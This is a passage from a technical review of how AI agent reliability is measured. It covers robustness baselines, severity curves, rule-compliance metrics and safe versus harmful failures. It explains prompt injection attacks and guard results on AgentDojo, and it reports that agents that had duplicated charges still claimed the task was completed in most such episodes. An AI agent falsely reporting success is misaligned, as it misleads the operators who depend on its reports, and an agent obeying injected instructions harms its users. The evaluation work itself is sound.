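| Trained further on perturbed prompts | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Training on perturbed prompts raised perturbed accuracy by 20.6 points over the original models, but ordinary training raised it by 20.1, so the perturbations themselves added only half a point. Clean accuracy fell by a point.

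The 20.1-point gain can't be an accuracy gain in the usual sense, because clean accuracy rose by less than five points. Before further training, DeepSeek-Coder scored 49.4% on clean prompts and 20.2% on perturbed ones. After ordinary further training, StarCoderBase-3B scored 25.3% and 23.6%, so it did better than DeepSeek-Coder on perturbed prompts with about half the clean accuracy. Further training of either kind evidently made the models less sensitive to the wording of a prompt, perhaps because it taught them to follow instructions rather than continue a text, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

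The measured benefit of training on perturbed prompts therefore depends on the baseline. The robustness gain is very large compared with the original models, but averages about 1.3 points of effective robustness compared with a line through the six models that had ordinary further training. Six models are too few for a firm estimate, and two of them are the same model at different numerical precision.

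The effect also varied widely between models. Compared with ordinary training, training on perturbed prompts raised the perturbed accuracy of one CodeLlama model by 3.9 points and lowered DeepSeek-Coder's by 2.8. Without that CodeLlama model, the average change in perturbed accuracy would be slightly negative. StarCoderBase-1B became more robust by the usual metric, with its relative degradation falling from 16.0% to 12.4%, but its clean accuracy fell from 21.3% to 20.2% and its perturbed accuracy from 17.9% to 17.7%.

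Liu and colleagues report a very small p-value (about 2 × 10⁻²¹) for the effect of further training on robustness, but that test compares the trained models with the originals. When they compared training with and without perturbations on test prompts that mixed all kinds of change, they found no statistically significant differences. With six models, this second comparison could have detected only a very consistent effect.

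*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) raised the average robust pass of CodeGen models from 14.79% to 21.74%. Robust pass also rises when a model simply solves more problems, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the models became more robust or only more accurate. The share of clean successes lost to changes in code syntax also fell, from 95.02% to 54.95%. This is better evidence of a robustness gain because a modest accuracy gain would not normally produce so large a drop.

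Their method also targets the gap directly. One component gives the model a piece of code and an altered version of it, and penalises differences between its predictions on the parts the two versions share. Better general coding ability would not by itself reduce that penalty.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability, in which they include consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, is independent of capability. A capable system can be unreliable, they note, and a weaker one can be highly reliable on the tasks it can do. They also found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while their overall reliability score rose only a little. They conclude that better models will not automatically be reliable, so evaluators should measure reliability separately.

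In an appendix, they answer the objection that capability will eventually make this unnecessary. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Since agents are becoming more accurate, the objection goes, reliability will come as a by-product of capability.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the point about a perfect agent but call it vacuous in practice. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, as A and B do under tool faults.

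The objection that a robustness gain is only an accuracy gain is stronger at high accuracy than at moderate accuracy. By the same reasoning that gives pass^k a minimum, an agent with accuracy μ has an outcome consistency of at least (2μ − 1)². At an accuracy of 0.80, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. The minimum rises to 0.81 at an accuracy of 0.95 and to 0.96 at 0.99. Higher accuracy therefore does force consistency up, but mostly in the last few points before 100%. The best full-pass rate on Bank-World's single assignments was 55%, where the minimum is only 0.01.

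An agent could solve every clean task and still fail when a customer rephrases one, because clean accuracy covers only the original wording. The objection that a robustness gain is only an accuracy gain therefore holds only if "accuracy" means accuracy over every form a request might take. Robustness is then part of capability by definition, and a benchmark that tests one wording does not measure capability in that sense.

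The evidence that robustness is independent of accuracy is weaker than the conceptual argument for it. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improved with model size, and on GAIA it was one of the few qualities that clearly improved with accuracy. Smaller models, however, were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. This may be partly because the consistency metric also gives high scores for reliable failure, which Rabanser and colleagues suggest is why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

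One way to test whether a robustness gain is only an accuracy gain is to compare perturbed accuracy with a baseline predicted from clean accuracy. If clean accuracy predicts perturbed accuracy almost perfectly, as it did for image classifiers on ImageNetV2, there is little separate robustness to measure. If models with the same clean accuracy differ widely on perturbed tasks, robustness is a distinct quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash support the second possibility, because on APEX-Agents they are four points apart on the clean tasks and 33 points apart on the variants. The 33-point gap is too large to be chance over 300 perturbed runs per model, but it comes from only one pair of models in one scaffold.

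### What someone deploying an agent needs to know

A company choosing an agent has good reason to ignore effective robustness. Its customers benefit from correct answers, and an agent that is more robust than its accuracy predicts may still give fewer of them. In Taori and colleagues' opening example, the less robust model gets more images right on both tests. Agent B has an effective robustness of −7.1 points and agent A has −1.4, but B still succeeds more often on average, whether or not customers word their requests cleanly.

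Effective robustness also depends on which other models are in the baseline. If next year's models lose less accuracy when tasks are reworded, an agent that hasn't changed can drop from above the baseline to below it, even though its perturbed accuracy is the same.

The company needs to know an agent's accuracy on its own mix of requests. If a share q of requests arrives in perturbed form, expected accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × perturbed accuracy. On the APEX-Agents scores, Flash has higher expected accuracy than DeepSeek-V4-Pro only if fewer than about 11% of requests are perturbed. By the same calculation on Liu and colleagues' averages, training on perturbed prompts produces more correct answers than ordinary training only if about two-thirds or more of prompts are perturbed.

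The distance from a baseline is more useful to people who build agents. A developer can spend the money on a better model if a robustness technique only moves the agent along the line, but has a reason to apply the technique to the next model too if it lifts the agent above the line. A company can also use the baseline before an upgrade. If the company's perturbations resemble the benchmark's, the line gives a first estimate of how many perturbed requests a more accurate model will handle. When the model handles far fewer in testing, that is a sign that something other than accuracy has changed.

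## Severity curves and the area under them

An agent's perturbed accuracy depends on the strength of the perturbation, which the evaluator chooses. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared an ordinary agent with one whose tool calls went through a protective wrapper. On a task called activate_customer, the ordinary agent succeeded in 92% of runs at a low fault level and 64% at a high one, while the wrapped agent succeeded in every run at both levels. The wrapper's benefit was therefore 8 percentage points at the low level and 36 at the high one, and a test at a single level would have shown only one of these figures.

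A severity curve plots success against the strength of the perturbation, starting from the clean task at level 0. Many agent benchmarks provide only two points on the curve. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 models with each type of noise either on or off. GPT-5.2's success on customer-service tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.61 under tool noise, but these two results don't show whether half as much noise would have lowered it by 0.10 or not at all.

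The area under the curve reduces it to one number. If S(x) is the success rate at severity x, and the tests run from 0 to M, then

area = (1/M) × ∫₀^M S(x) dx.

The area under a severity curve, divided by the width of the severity range, is the agent's average success over that range. Evaluators usually test a few levels and join the points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule). For four equally spaced levels with success rates s₀ to s₃, the average is (s₀/2 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃/2) / 3.

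Agents A and B have no severity levels, so the table uses two more invented agents, X and Y.

| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.683 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.742 |

Y has the larger area because it loses much less at levels 2 and 3.

### Mean corruption error

The best-known metric of this kind comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels each. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate at level s of corruption c, its corruption error is

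CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_ref(s, c),

where the reference is AlexNet, an early neural network. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The sum over levels is a simple form of area under the error curve, with equal weight on each level. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

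A relative version of the corruption error subtracts the clean error from the error at each level, for both the classifier and the reference. Suppose a classifier has a clean error of 24% and errors of 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80% at the five levels of one corruption. The reference has a clean error of 44% and errors of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The corruption error is 265/350, or 75.7%, but the relative version is (265 − 120) / (350 − 220), or 111.5%. The classifier makes fewer mistakes than the reference at every level, but in total its error rises more above its clean error.

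ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher accuracy explained most of the apparent progress since AlexNet and that robustness itself had barely changed.

They also write that any baseline can serve as the reference, but the choice can change how classifiers rank. Suppose classifier P has average errors of 20% on one corruption and 60% on another, while Q has 30% and 45%. With a reference whose errors are 40% and 80%, P has the lower mCE, at 62.5% to Q's 65.6%. With a reference that is always wrong, Q has the lower mCE, at 37.5% to P's 40%. Agent research has no agreed equivalent of AlexNet, and a commercial model would be a poor candidate because its provider can change or withdraw it.

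### The reliability surface

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, extends the severity curve to three axes. The reliability surface R(k, ε, λ) is an agent's pass^k when its instructions are reworded with intensity ε and its tools fail with intensity λ. Both intensities run from 0 to 1. Gupta derives three summaries from it: a volume, a degradation gradient (how fast R changes along each axis) and a critical threshold. The volume is

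V = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∫₁^kmax R(k, ε, λ) dk dε dλ,

and the critical threshold is the point (k\*, ε\*, λ\*) at which R drops below an acceptable level θ.

The experiment used 20 tasks, five each from scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. It tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted every task twice at each combination of three rewording levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and two fault levels (0 and 0.2), for 480 episodes per model. Another 320 episodes tested individual fault types, bringing the total to 1,280.

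Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. These percentages match 155 and 141 successes out of 160 episodes, pooled across both scaffolds and both fault levels. The 14-episode drop is weaker evidence than it would be from 160 independent trials, because each task contributes eight episodes at each wording level. Two tasks that became much harder after rewording could account for the whole drop.

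The grid does not support the volume integral, which covers ε and λ from 0 to 1. The experiment stopped at 0.2 on both axes, so it covered only 4% of that square. Part of the rest is not worth measuring, because at λ = 1 every tool call fails and no agent can do the task. The fault axis has only two tested points, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown. Raising kmax also increases the volume even though the agent has not changed.

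Gupta reports volumes of 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion, both running Gemini. These values fit a plain average over the six tested conditions. Twenty tasks under six conditions make 120 pairs of runs, and an agent passes a pair if both runs succeed, so an average would mean that ReAct passed 108 pairs and Reflexion 105. The values cannot be integrals over the tested region, because such an integral is at most 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04 when k runs from 1 to 2.

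On that reading, the gap of 0.025 amounts to three pairs. In the case most favourable to ReAct, ReAct alone passed those three and the two agents had the same result on every other pair. Even that would be weak evidence, because a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row 25% of the time. If all 120 pairs were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.041. Each agent would need about 1,300 pairs for a gap of 0.025 to be twice its standard error.

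Gupta's recovery figures point the same way but are also inconclusive. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

The critical threshold is similarly hard to locate. Several combinations of k, ε and λ can bring R down to θ, so the threshold is usually a boundary rather than a single point. If an agent is tested only at fault levels 0 and 0.2, and passes at 0 but fails at 0.2, its threshold could be anywhere between them.

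*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) sets a useful standard for locating thresholds. The experiments repeatedly feed a model's output back to it, insert disruptive text, and estimate how many tokens of that text it takes for half the runs to end differently. A threshold counts as located only if its 95% interval lies inside the range of doses tested. The analysis also subtracts the rate at which two undisturbed runs end differently.

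### Fault rates have a unit

Gupta's results don't support his conclusion that faults degrade agents more steeply than rewording does. Between the lowest and highest tested levels, ReAct lost 7.5 points on both the fault axis and the wording axis, and Reflexion lost 10 points on both. Even if the slopes differed, the comparison would mean little, because a level of 0.2 measures something different on each axis.

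An operator can measure the failure rate of tool calls from server logs, but its effect on a task depends on how many calls the task takes. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance that a five-call task meets at least one fault is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In ReliabilityBench, the setting λ = 0.2 corresponds to an actual failure rate of 17.5%. At that rate, and with the average call counts that Gupta reports, about a third of scheduling tasks (2.1 calls) would meet a fault, compared with about two-thirds of travel tasks (5.4 calls).

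Longer tasks make the difference larger. Qwen3.5-122B took an average of 156 steps on the planning tasks in *AgentCE-Bench* (2026). If each step made one call, rejecting 10% of calls would cause about 16 failures per task. *AgentCE-Bench* tested this model with rejection rates of 0, 10% and 30% and found that success fell with each increase, with longer and harder tasks particularly sensitive.

An evaluator can plot the same results against the fault rate per call or against the chance that a task meets at least one fault, and the agent with the larger area under its curve can differ between the two plots. Suppose severity levels 1 to 3 for agents X and Y are fault rates of 10%, 20% and 40% per call, and every task takes ten calls. The chances of at least one fault are then 65%, 89% and 99%.

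| Horizontal axis | Area for X | Area for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Level number | 0.683 | 0.742 |
| Fault rate per call | 0.625 | 0.728 |
| Chance that a task meets a fault | 0.795 | 0.770 |

The last scale stretches the mild end of the curve, where X is better, and compresses the severe end. Both physical scales are reasonable, so the evaluator needs to state which one they used to compute the area.

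The fault rate also leaves out what kind of fault occurs and how long it lasts. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a timeout added 0.53 steps to an agent's run on average, and a renamed parameter added 1.85. Duration matters because retrying helps with a brief outage but not with a tool that is permanently unavailable. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults in its experiments, where a mix with many permanent faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

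ReliabilityBench changes the kind of fault along with the rate. Its light setting has timeouts, delays and empty replies. The medium setting adds rate limits, truncated replies, changed data formats and stale data, and the heavy setting adds failures that spread from one tool to others. A drop in performance from one level to the next could therefore come from either change. Rabanser and colleagues use a fixed mix of seven fault types, with 30% timeouts and 25% server errors. Raising the rate while keeping such a mix would make the curve easier to interpret.

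### Wording intensity has no unit

Gupta calculates ε by summing weights for the kinds of rewording applied to a task. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the same ε does not always mean the same changes. In his definitions, ε = 0.1 means synonyms only, and paraphrases and mid-task corrections first appear at 0.3. In the experiment, ε = 0.1 also includes new date formats and reordered constraints, and ε = 0.2 includes paraphrases and corrections. If he had labelled those levels 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' slopes would have halved.

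Some benchmarks define severity by how much they change or add. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot control models with 22 perturbations at three severity levels. Its typos corrupt 3%, 10% or 24% of the characters in an instruction, and its distractors add one, two or three irrelevant clauses. *ComplexMCP* (2026) varies the number of irrelevant tools offered to the agent, and several models succeeded less often as that number rose.

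Counting changes to the input makes a severity level reproducible, but it does not measure difficulty. Replacing 85% of the words that have synonyms might barely affect an agent, while adding one clause can make it fail. With one distracting clause, the robot model OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its clean success, and it stayed near zero with two and three. Five of the other models kept roughly 60% to 73% of their clean success at every level.

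A scale may also fail to put its levels in order of difficulty. *RobustExplain* (2026) tests how stable a model's explanations of product recommendations are when the user's data is corrupted. Its scores at noise levels 1 to 5 were 0.538, 0.535, 0.527, 0.519 and 0.526. The model may be robust to more noise, or the five levels may hardly differ for it. Testing a system known to be sensitive to noise would help distinguish these possibilities.

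### Range and weights

X has the larger area over levels 0 to 1 (0.875 against 0.79) and over levels 0 to 2 (0.80 against 0.77). Y has the larger area only when the range extends to level 3. A benchmark designer who adds a harsher level can therefore change which agent scores higher without either agent behaving differently.

The area also implies how often each level occurs. With four equally spaced levels, the trapezoid rule gives weights of 17%, 33%, 33% and 17%, so level 3 counts as much as the clean task. Suppose that in actual use 70% of requests are clean, 20% are at level 1, 8% at level 2 and 2% at level 3. Expected success is then

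X: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.854,

and 0.787 for Y by the same calculation. X is the better agent for this operator, although Y wins on area by almost six points.

Expected frequencies are easiest to justify for tool faults, because an operator can count past failures, and harder to estimate for changes in wording. Weighting by expected frequency also gives little weight to rare, severe failures. During an outage at level 3, Y would complete more than twice as many tasks as X, so a hospital or payment company might choose Y.

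If one agent does at least as well as another at every severity, the area under its curve is at least as large whatever the scale, range or weights, though the size of the gap still depends on those choices.

### Thresholds of usefulness

An operator may switch an agent off once its success rate falls below some minimum. Success below that point has no practical value, but it still adds to the area. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, propose a metric for image classifiers that leaves it out. If a(δ) is performance under a perturbation of size δ, and τ is the lowest acceptable performance, then

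EVP(τ) = ∫₀^D a(δ) dδ,

where D is the smallest perturbation at which performance falls below τ. Their more general formula weights each perturbation size by its probability, as in the calculation with expected frequencies, and the version above treats all sizes as equally likely.

The table gives the metric for X and Y, computed with linear interpolation between the levels. The values are divided by 3 to make them comparable with the areas.

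| Minimum success rate τ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.594 | 0.742 |
| 0.70 | 0.447 | 0.581 |
| 0.75 | 0.398 | 0.391 |
| 0.80 | 0.347 | 0 |

Y is better if the operator accepts 70% success, X is better if the operator requires 80%, and they are nearly tied at 75%. McCoppin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real classifiers. Above a threshold of about 95% accuracy, an ordinarily trained model scored best. As the threshold fell, the best model was one trained on larger adversarial perturbations.

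The threshold should be based on the application's costs. McCoppin and colleagues use the example of a handwriting reader for sorting mail, where an error rate above 5% would cost more than the labour saved. For an agent, the minimum accuracy depends on who catches its mistakes. A tool that drafts replies for staff can be useful at 60%, while one that issues refunds unsupervised may need 99%.

With a hard threshold of τ = 0.80, Y gets no credit because it only just meets the minimum on clean tasks, although it misses by just two points at level 1. McCoppin and colleagues mention softer thresholds as future work. The metric also needs closely spaced levels, because their estimation formula sets any tested point below τ to zero before joining the points. With only four levels and τ = 0.70, the formula gives Y 0.633 instead of 0.581.

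### Why the curve should be plotted

Two very different agents can have the same area. An agent that scores 0.60 at every severity level has an area of 0.60, and so does one that scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 as severity increases. The first is mediocre throughout, while the second is good in normal conditions but unreliable in bad ones.

The area can also hide a clear difference at one severity level. With 50 independent trials per level, the area gap between X and Y is 0.058 with a standard error of 0.045, which is inconclusive. At level 3 alone, Y leads by 0.35 with a standard error of 0.094, which is well beyond chance, but X's lead at the mild end offsets this in the area.

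Chen and colleagues found severity curves of several shapes among their robot models. As motion blur increased over three levels, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5%, 28.6% and then 2.2% of its clean success. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every level, so slight blur removed about a third of its success and heavier blur removed almost nothing more. A developer would need to improve TBD-VLA's handling of slight blur, but might find OpenVLA-OFT adequate wherever the camera stays fairly steady.

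Severity curves also vary among agents that use office and phone apps. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested assistants on 143 tasks while making their tools fail with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate stayed between 40% and 45%, and the much smaller Qwen 3 4B's stayed between 18% and 20%. Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 20% to 8%. However, its success rate in the main results was only 10.0%, so the apparent fall may partly reflect an unusually good result at the lowest failure probability.

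Small rises and falls along a curve may be noise. Each point in LIBERO-MOR comes from 200 episodes, so one changed result moves the success rate by half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues warn that small reversals can arise by chance. Error bars on each point help readers avoid reading too much into small changes.

The main argument against curves is that every extra level needs a full set of runs. An evaluator with a small budget could test the agent on the clean task, at the fault rate of an ordinary week and at the fault rate of the worst day on record. Publishing the success rate at each level requires no further runs, and it lets operators apply their own weights or minimum, which they could not do from the area alone.

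## Telling safe failures from harmful ones

A success rate counts all failures alike, but some do far more harm than others. Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $50 and email a receipt. The charge goes through, but the payment tool times out before confirming it, so the agent can't tell whether the customer has paid. An agent that stops and reports the problem fails safely, but if it sends the charge again, the customer pays $100.

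A third agent looks up the customer's charges, finds the payment and sends the receipt. A fourth charges the customer again, notices the duplicate, refunds it and sends the receipt. Both may score 1, although the fourth took the customer's money twice. The four trials differ in whether the agent completed the task and whether it broke a rule or caused damage.

| | No rule broken, no damage | Rule broken or damage done |
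|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Completed cleanly (finds the charge, sends the receipt) | Completed with a rule broken (charges twice, refunds one) |
| Task not completed | Safe failure (stops and reports) | Harmful failure (charges twice) |

The harm rate is the share of trials in the right-hand column. It includes completed tasks because a double charge can cause harm that a refund does not undo, such as an overdraft fee.

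### How faults bring out harm

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured duplicated actions in 25,930 episodes of simulated office work, including billing, email and software releases. Nine models encountered faults such as timeouts, and the grader counted every action that took effect, including duplicates the agent later reversed.

Without faults, the agents duplicated no requests. When a request went through but the confirmation was lost, the six most capable models duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked whether it had gone through before retrying. When the timed-out request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because their check found nothing and they sent the request again. The rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7, a difference that would not have appeared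 in a test without faults.

Agents did less harm when they could not look up their actions afterwards. The capable models duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with 28% of those they could look up reliably. When they could not look up an action, they asked a human operator in 87% of episodes.

Some harm depends on the tools more than on the agent. When the network delivered a request twice, eight of the nine models had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%, because they saw no error and most tools gave them no way to prevent duplicates. An idempotency key prevents them by labeling a request so that the service carries it out only once, however often it arrives. In a version where every tool accepted these keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Harm rates are therefore comparable only between agents that use the same tools.

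### Completion that counts only when no rule is broken

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attached rules to 375 tasks in three web applications, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record. Their main metric, Completion under Policy (CuP), is

CuP = (1/T) × Σₜ Cₜ × 1[Vₜ = 0],

where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t, Vₜ is the number of rule violations, and the last term is 1 when there were none. Three open agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but their CuP was 15.0%. About 38% of their completions therefore broke at least one rule.

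CuP gives 0 to every outcome except completing the task without a violation, so an agent that stops to ask scores the same as one that deletes the wrong record. As Levy and colleagues write, CuP penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness, but it penalises them equally. Their Risk Ratio fills part of the gap by dividing the number of violations of one type of rule by the number of rules of that type, whether or not the agent completed the tasks. They describe it as an indication of severity, but the formula only counts violations.

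The number of rules also affects CuP, much as the number of variants affects a worst-case score. CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Some of that drop is expected by chance, since an agent that follows each of five rules 95% of the time breaks at least one in 23% of trials. Tasks with many rules may also be harder in other ways.

### Usefulness and harm under attack

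Some harm is deliberate, as in a prompt injection attack, where someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of such attacks, uses three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack, a version of CuP, is the share of attacked trials in which the agent solves the user's task with no side effects from the attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

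Researchers still use these scores. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for security work, used 32 AgentDojo tasks with two attacks each to test guards that screen an agent's actions.

| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Benign tasks completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| S1 guard | 4 | 13 |
| S2 guard | 2 | 22 |

The S1 guard prevented 12 attacks but caused ten benign tasks to fail, while the S2 guard prevented 14 and caused one to fail. A third guard, which matched fixed text patterns, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks with it, compared with 42 with no guard. The guard with the best attack score may therefore be the least useful.

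A guard can also block legitimate actions without preventing any attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and neither carried out an attacker's goal even without a defence. Adding a strict list of permitted actions blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and benign utility fell from 100% to 80%. The test used one type of attack and 20 pairs of task and attack, so it is weak evidence that the models resist attacks in general.

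The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used a strict definition, which requires the agent to carry out the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts with wrong or missing details. An agent that tries to pay the attacker but mistypes the account number has done no damage, but it could get the number right another time.

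*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that renaming a tool in AgentDojo had little effect on attack success, but benign utility fell by 5.4 points on tasks that needed the tool and rose by 5.2 points on the others. The study calls this effect suggestive, and the rise on tasks that never used the tool is a reason to interpret it cautiously.

### The safe failure fraction

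IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has a metric for how equipment fails. A safe failure in its sense triggers the protection when nothing is wrong, as when a faulty sensor shuts down a boiler. A dangerous failure leaves the protection unable to act. The safe failure fraction is

SFF = (safe + dangerous detected) / (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected),

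where each term is a failure rate. According to exida's *SFF*, a glossary entry from a functional-safety firm, a detected dangerous failure counts in the numerator only if the system announces it and a procedure for repair or shutdown exists. A glossary from Schneider Electric leaves detected failures out of the numerator, which gives a lower figure for the same equipment.

For an agent, the simplest equivalent is safe failures divided by all failures. Suppose agent A fails 30% of clean trials and agent B fails 20%. A fails safely on 25% of clean trials and harmfully on 5%, while B fails safely on 5% and harmfully on 15%. Neither agent breaks a rule when it succeeds. A's safe failure fraction is 83% and B's is 25%.

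Detected failures are harder to classify as safe for agents than for machines. A machine that detects its own fault can shut down before anyone gets hurt, but an agent that notices it has charged a customer twice has already taken the money. A detected mistake should count as safe only if the agent catches it before acting.

An agent can also raise its safe failure fraction by refusing work. If B declined a quarter of the tasks it now completes, its failures would rise from 20% to 40% of trials and its safe failures from 5% to 25%. Its safe failure fraction would rise to 62.5%, but it would harm just as many customers. IEC 61508 avoids this problem by limiting the failure rate as well as setting requirements for the fraction, as Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* explains. Reports on agents should likewise give the harm rate next to the fraction.

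### Compliance and harm severity

Rabanser and colleagues split safety into how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are:

compliance = share of tasks with no violation

harm severity = 1 − average weight of the tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity).

Each task gets the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Higher scores are better on all three metrics, so a high harm severity score means mild harm.

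Harm severity is averaged only over tasks with violations, so it can get worse when an agent improves. The table shows four agents that each attempt 100 tasks.

| Violations | Compliance | Harm severity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 low, 2 high | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 2 high | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 8 low | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an agent stops committing the eight minor violations, its harm severity score falls from 0.60 to 0, because only the two severe ones remain in the average. If it then stops committing those too, the score rises to 1, because Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, the documentation for the study's public dashboard, assigns a score of 1 when there are no violations.

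The combined safety score works better because removing any violation raises it. It equals 1 minus the total weight of the violations divided by the number of tasks. However, the agent with two severe violations and the agent with eight minor ones both score 0.98, though few companies would consider two deleted databases and eight trivial slips equally bad.

On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that averaging doesn't hide these rare cases. Their 26 tasks are also too few to measure rare violations well. An agent that commits a severe violation once in 100 trials would have a 77% chance of completing a single run of all 26 tasks without committing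 one.

### Putting a cost on harm

A cost-weighted score states how bad a harm is relative to a success. Let S be the share of trials that the agent completes cleanly, H the harm rate, and c the cost of one harm, measured in successes. If a safe failure is worth nothing,

score = S − c × H.

With the outcomes assumed above, A scores 0.70 − 0.05c and B scores 0.80 − 0.15c.

| Cost of one harm (c) | A | B |
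|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −0.70 |

A is better once one harm outweighs one success. In general, the more successful agent loses its lead when c, the weight of a harm measured in successes, exceeds the difference in success rates divided by the difference in harm rates. Readers can use this crossover value without agreeing on c, because they only have to decide whether c is above or below it in their own work.

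The same reasoning shows when an agent should attempt a task at all. Suppose it succeeds with probability p and any failed attempt does harm. Attempting is worth p − c(1 − p) on average and stopping is worth 0, so attempting pays only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If every failure is harmful and each one cancels out c successes, an agent should attempt a task only when its probability of success is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c is 1, 80% when c is 4, and 99% when c is 99. If only a share h of failures is harmful, the threshold falls to hc / (1 + hc). Agent B succeeds 80% of the time and three-quarters of its failures are harmful, so it should stop attempting these tasks once c exceeds about 5.3.

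To use this rule, an agent needs a reasonably accurate estimate of its chance of success on each task. An agent that estimates its chance at 95% when it is really 70% will attempt tasks it should hand over.

When harms are severe, even small harm rates also matter, and small rates are hard to measure. An agent with no harmful trials in 300 could still have a true harm rate of about 1%. If one harm counts as much as 200 successes, a 1% rate would cancel two successes per trial, and an agent can achieve at most one. Test results alone could not justify letting that agent work unsupervised.

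### Failures that go unnoticed

In Li's experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Some could not have detected the duplicate, because a request that the network delivers twice produces no error. But others had received a timeout and retried.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* looked at a similar problem in research work. It split 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 dependent steps and inserted flaws such as altered data, false premises and misleading hints. Eight models attempted both the clean and flawed versions. Task accuracy requires a correct final answer reached by a valid method. The other three scores are averages over the steps from the first flaw onward. Task progression, for example, is the share of those steps in which the agent finishes the current subtask and produces what later steps need. The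 table gives the average points lost.

| Where the flaw is | Task accuracy | Correct information | Valid reasoning | Task progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 9.4 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Evidence | 21.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 50.7 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Conclusion | 31.5 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 17.5 |

With flawed evidence, the agents lost 21.7 points of accuracy but only 1.2 points of progression. They kept working through the steps toward a wrong answer, which *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* calls silent failure.

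Comparing those two figures overstates the effect, because one bad step in eight can reduce a task's accuracy to zero but its progression by only an eighth. Even the score for correct information, which measures errors directly, fell by only 3.8 points. It is fairer to compare progression with valid reasoning, which is also averaged over steps and fell by 6.2 points. That comparison still shows a gap, but a much smaller one.

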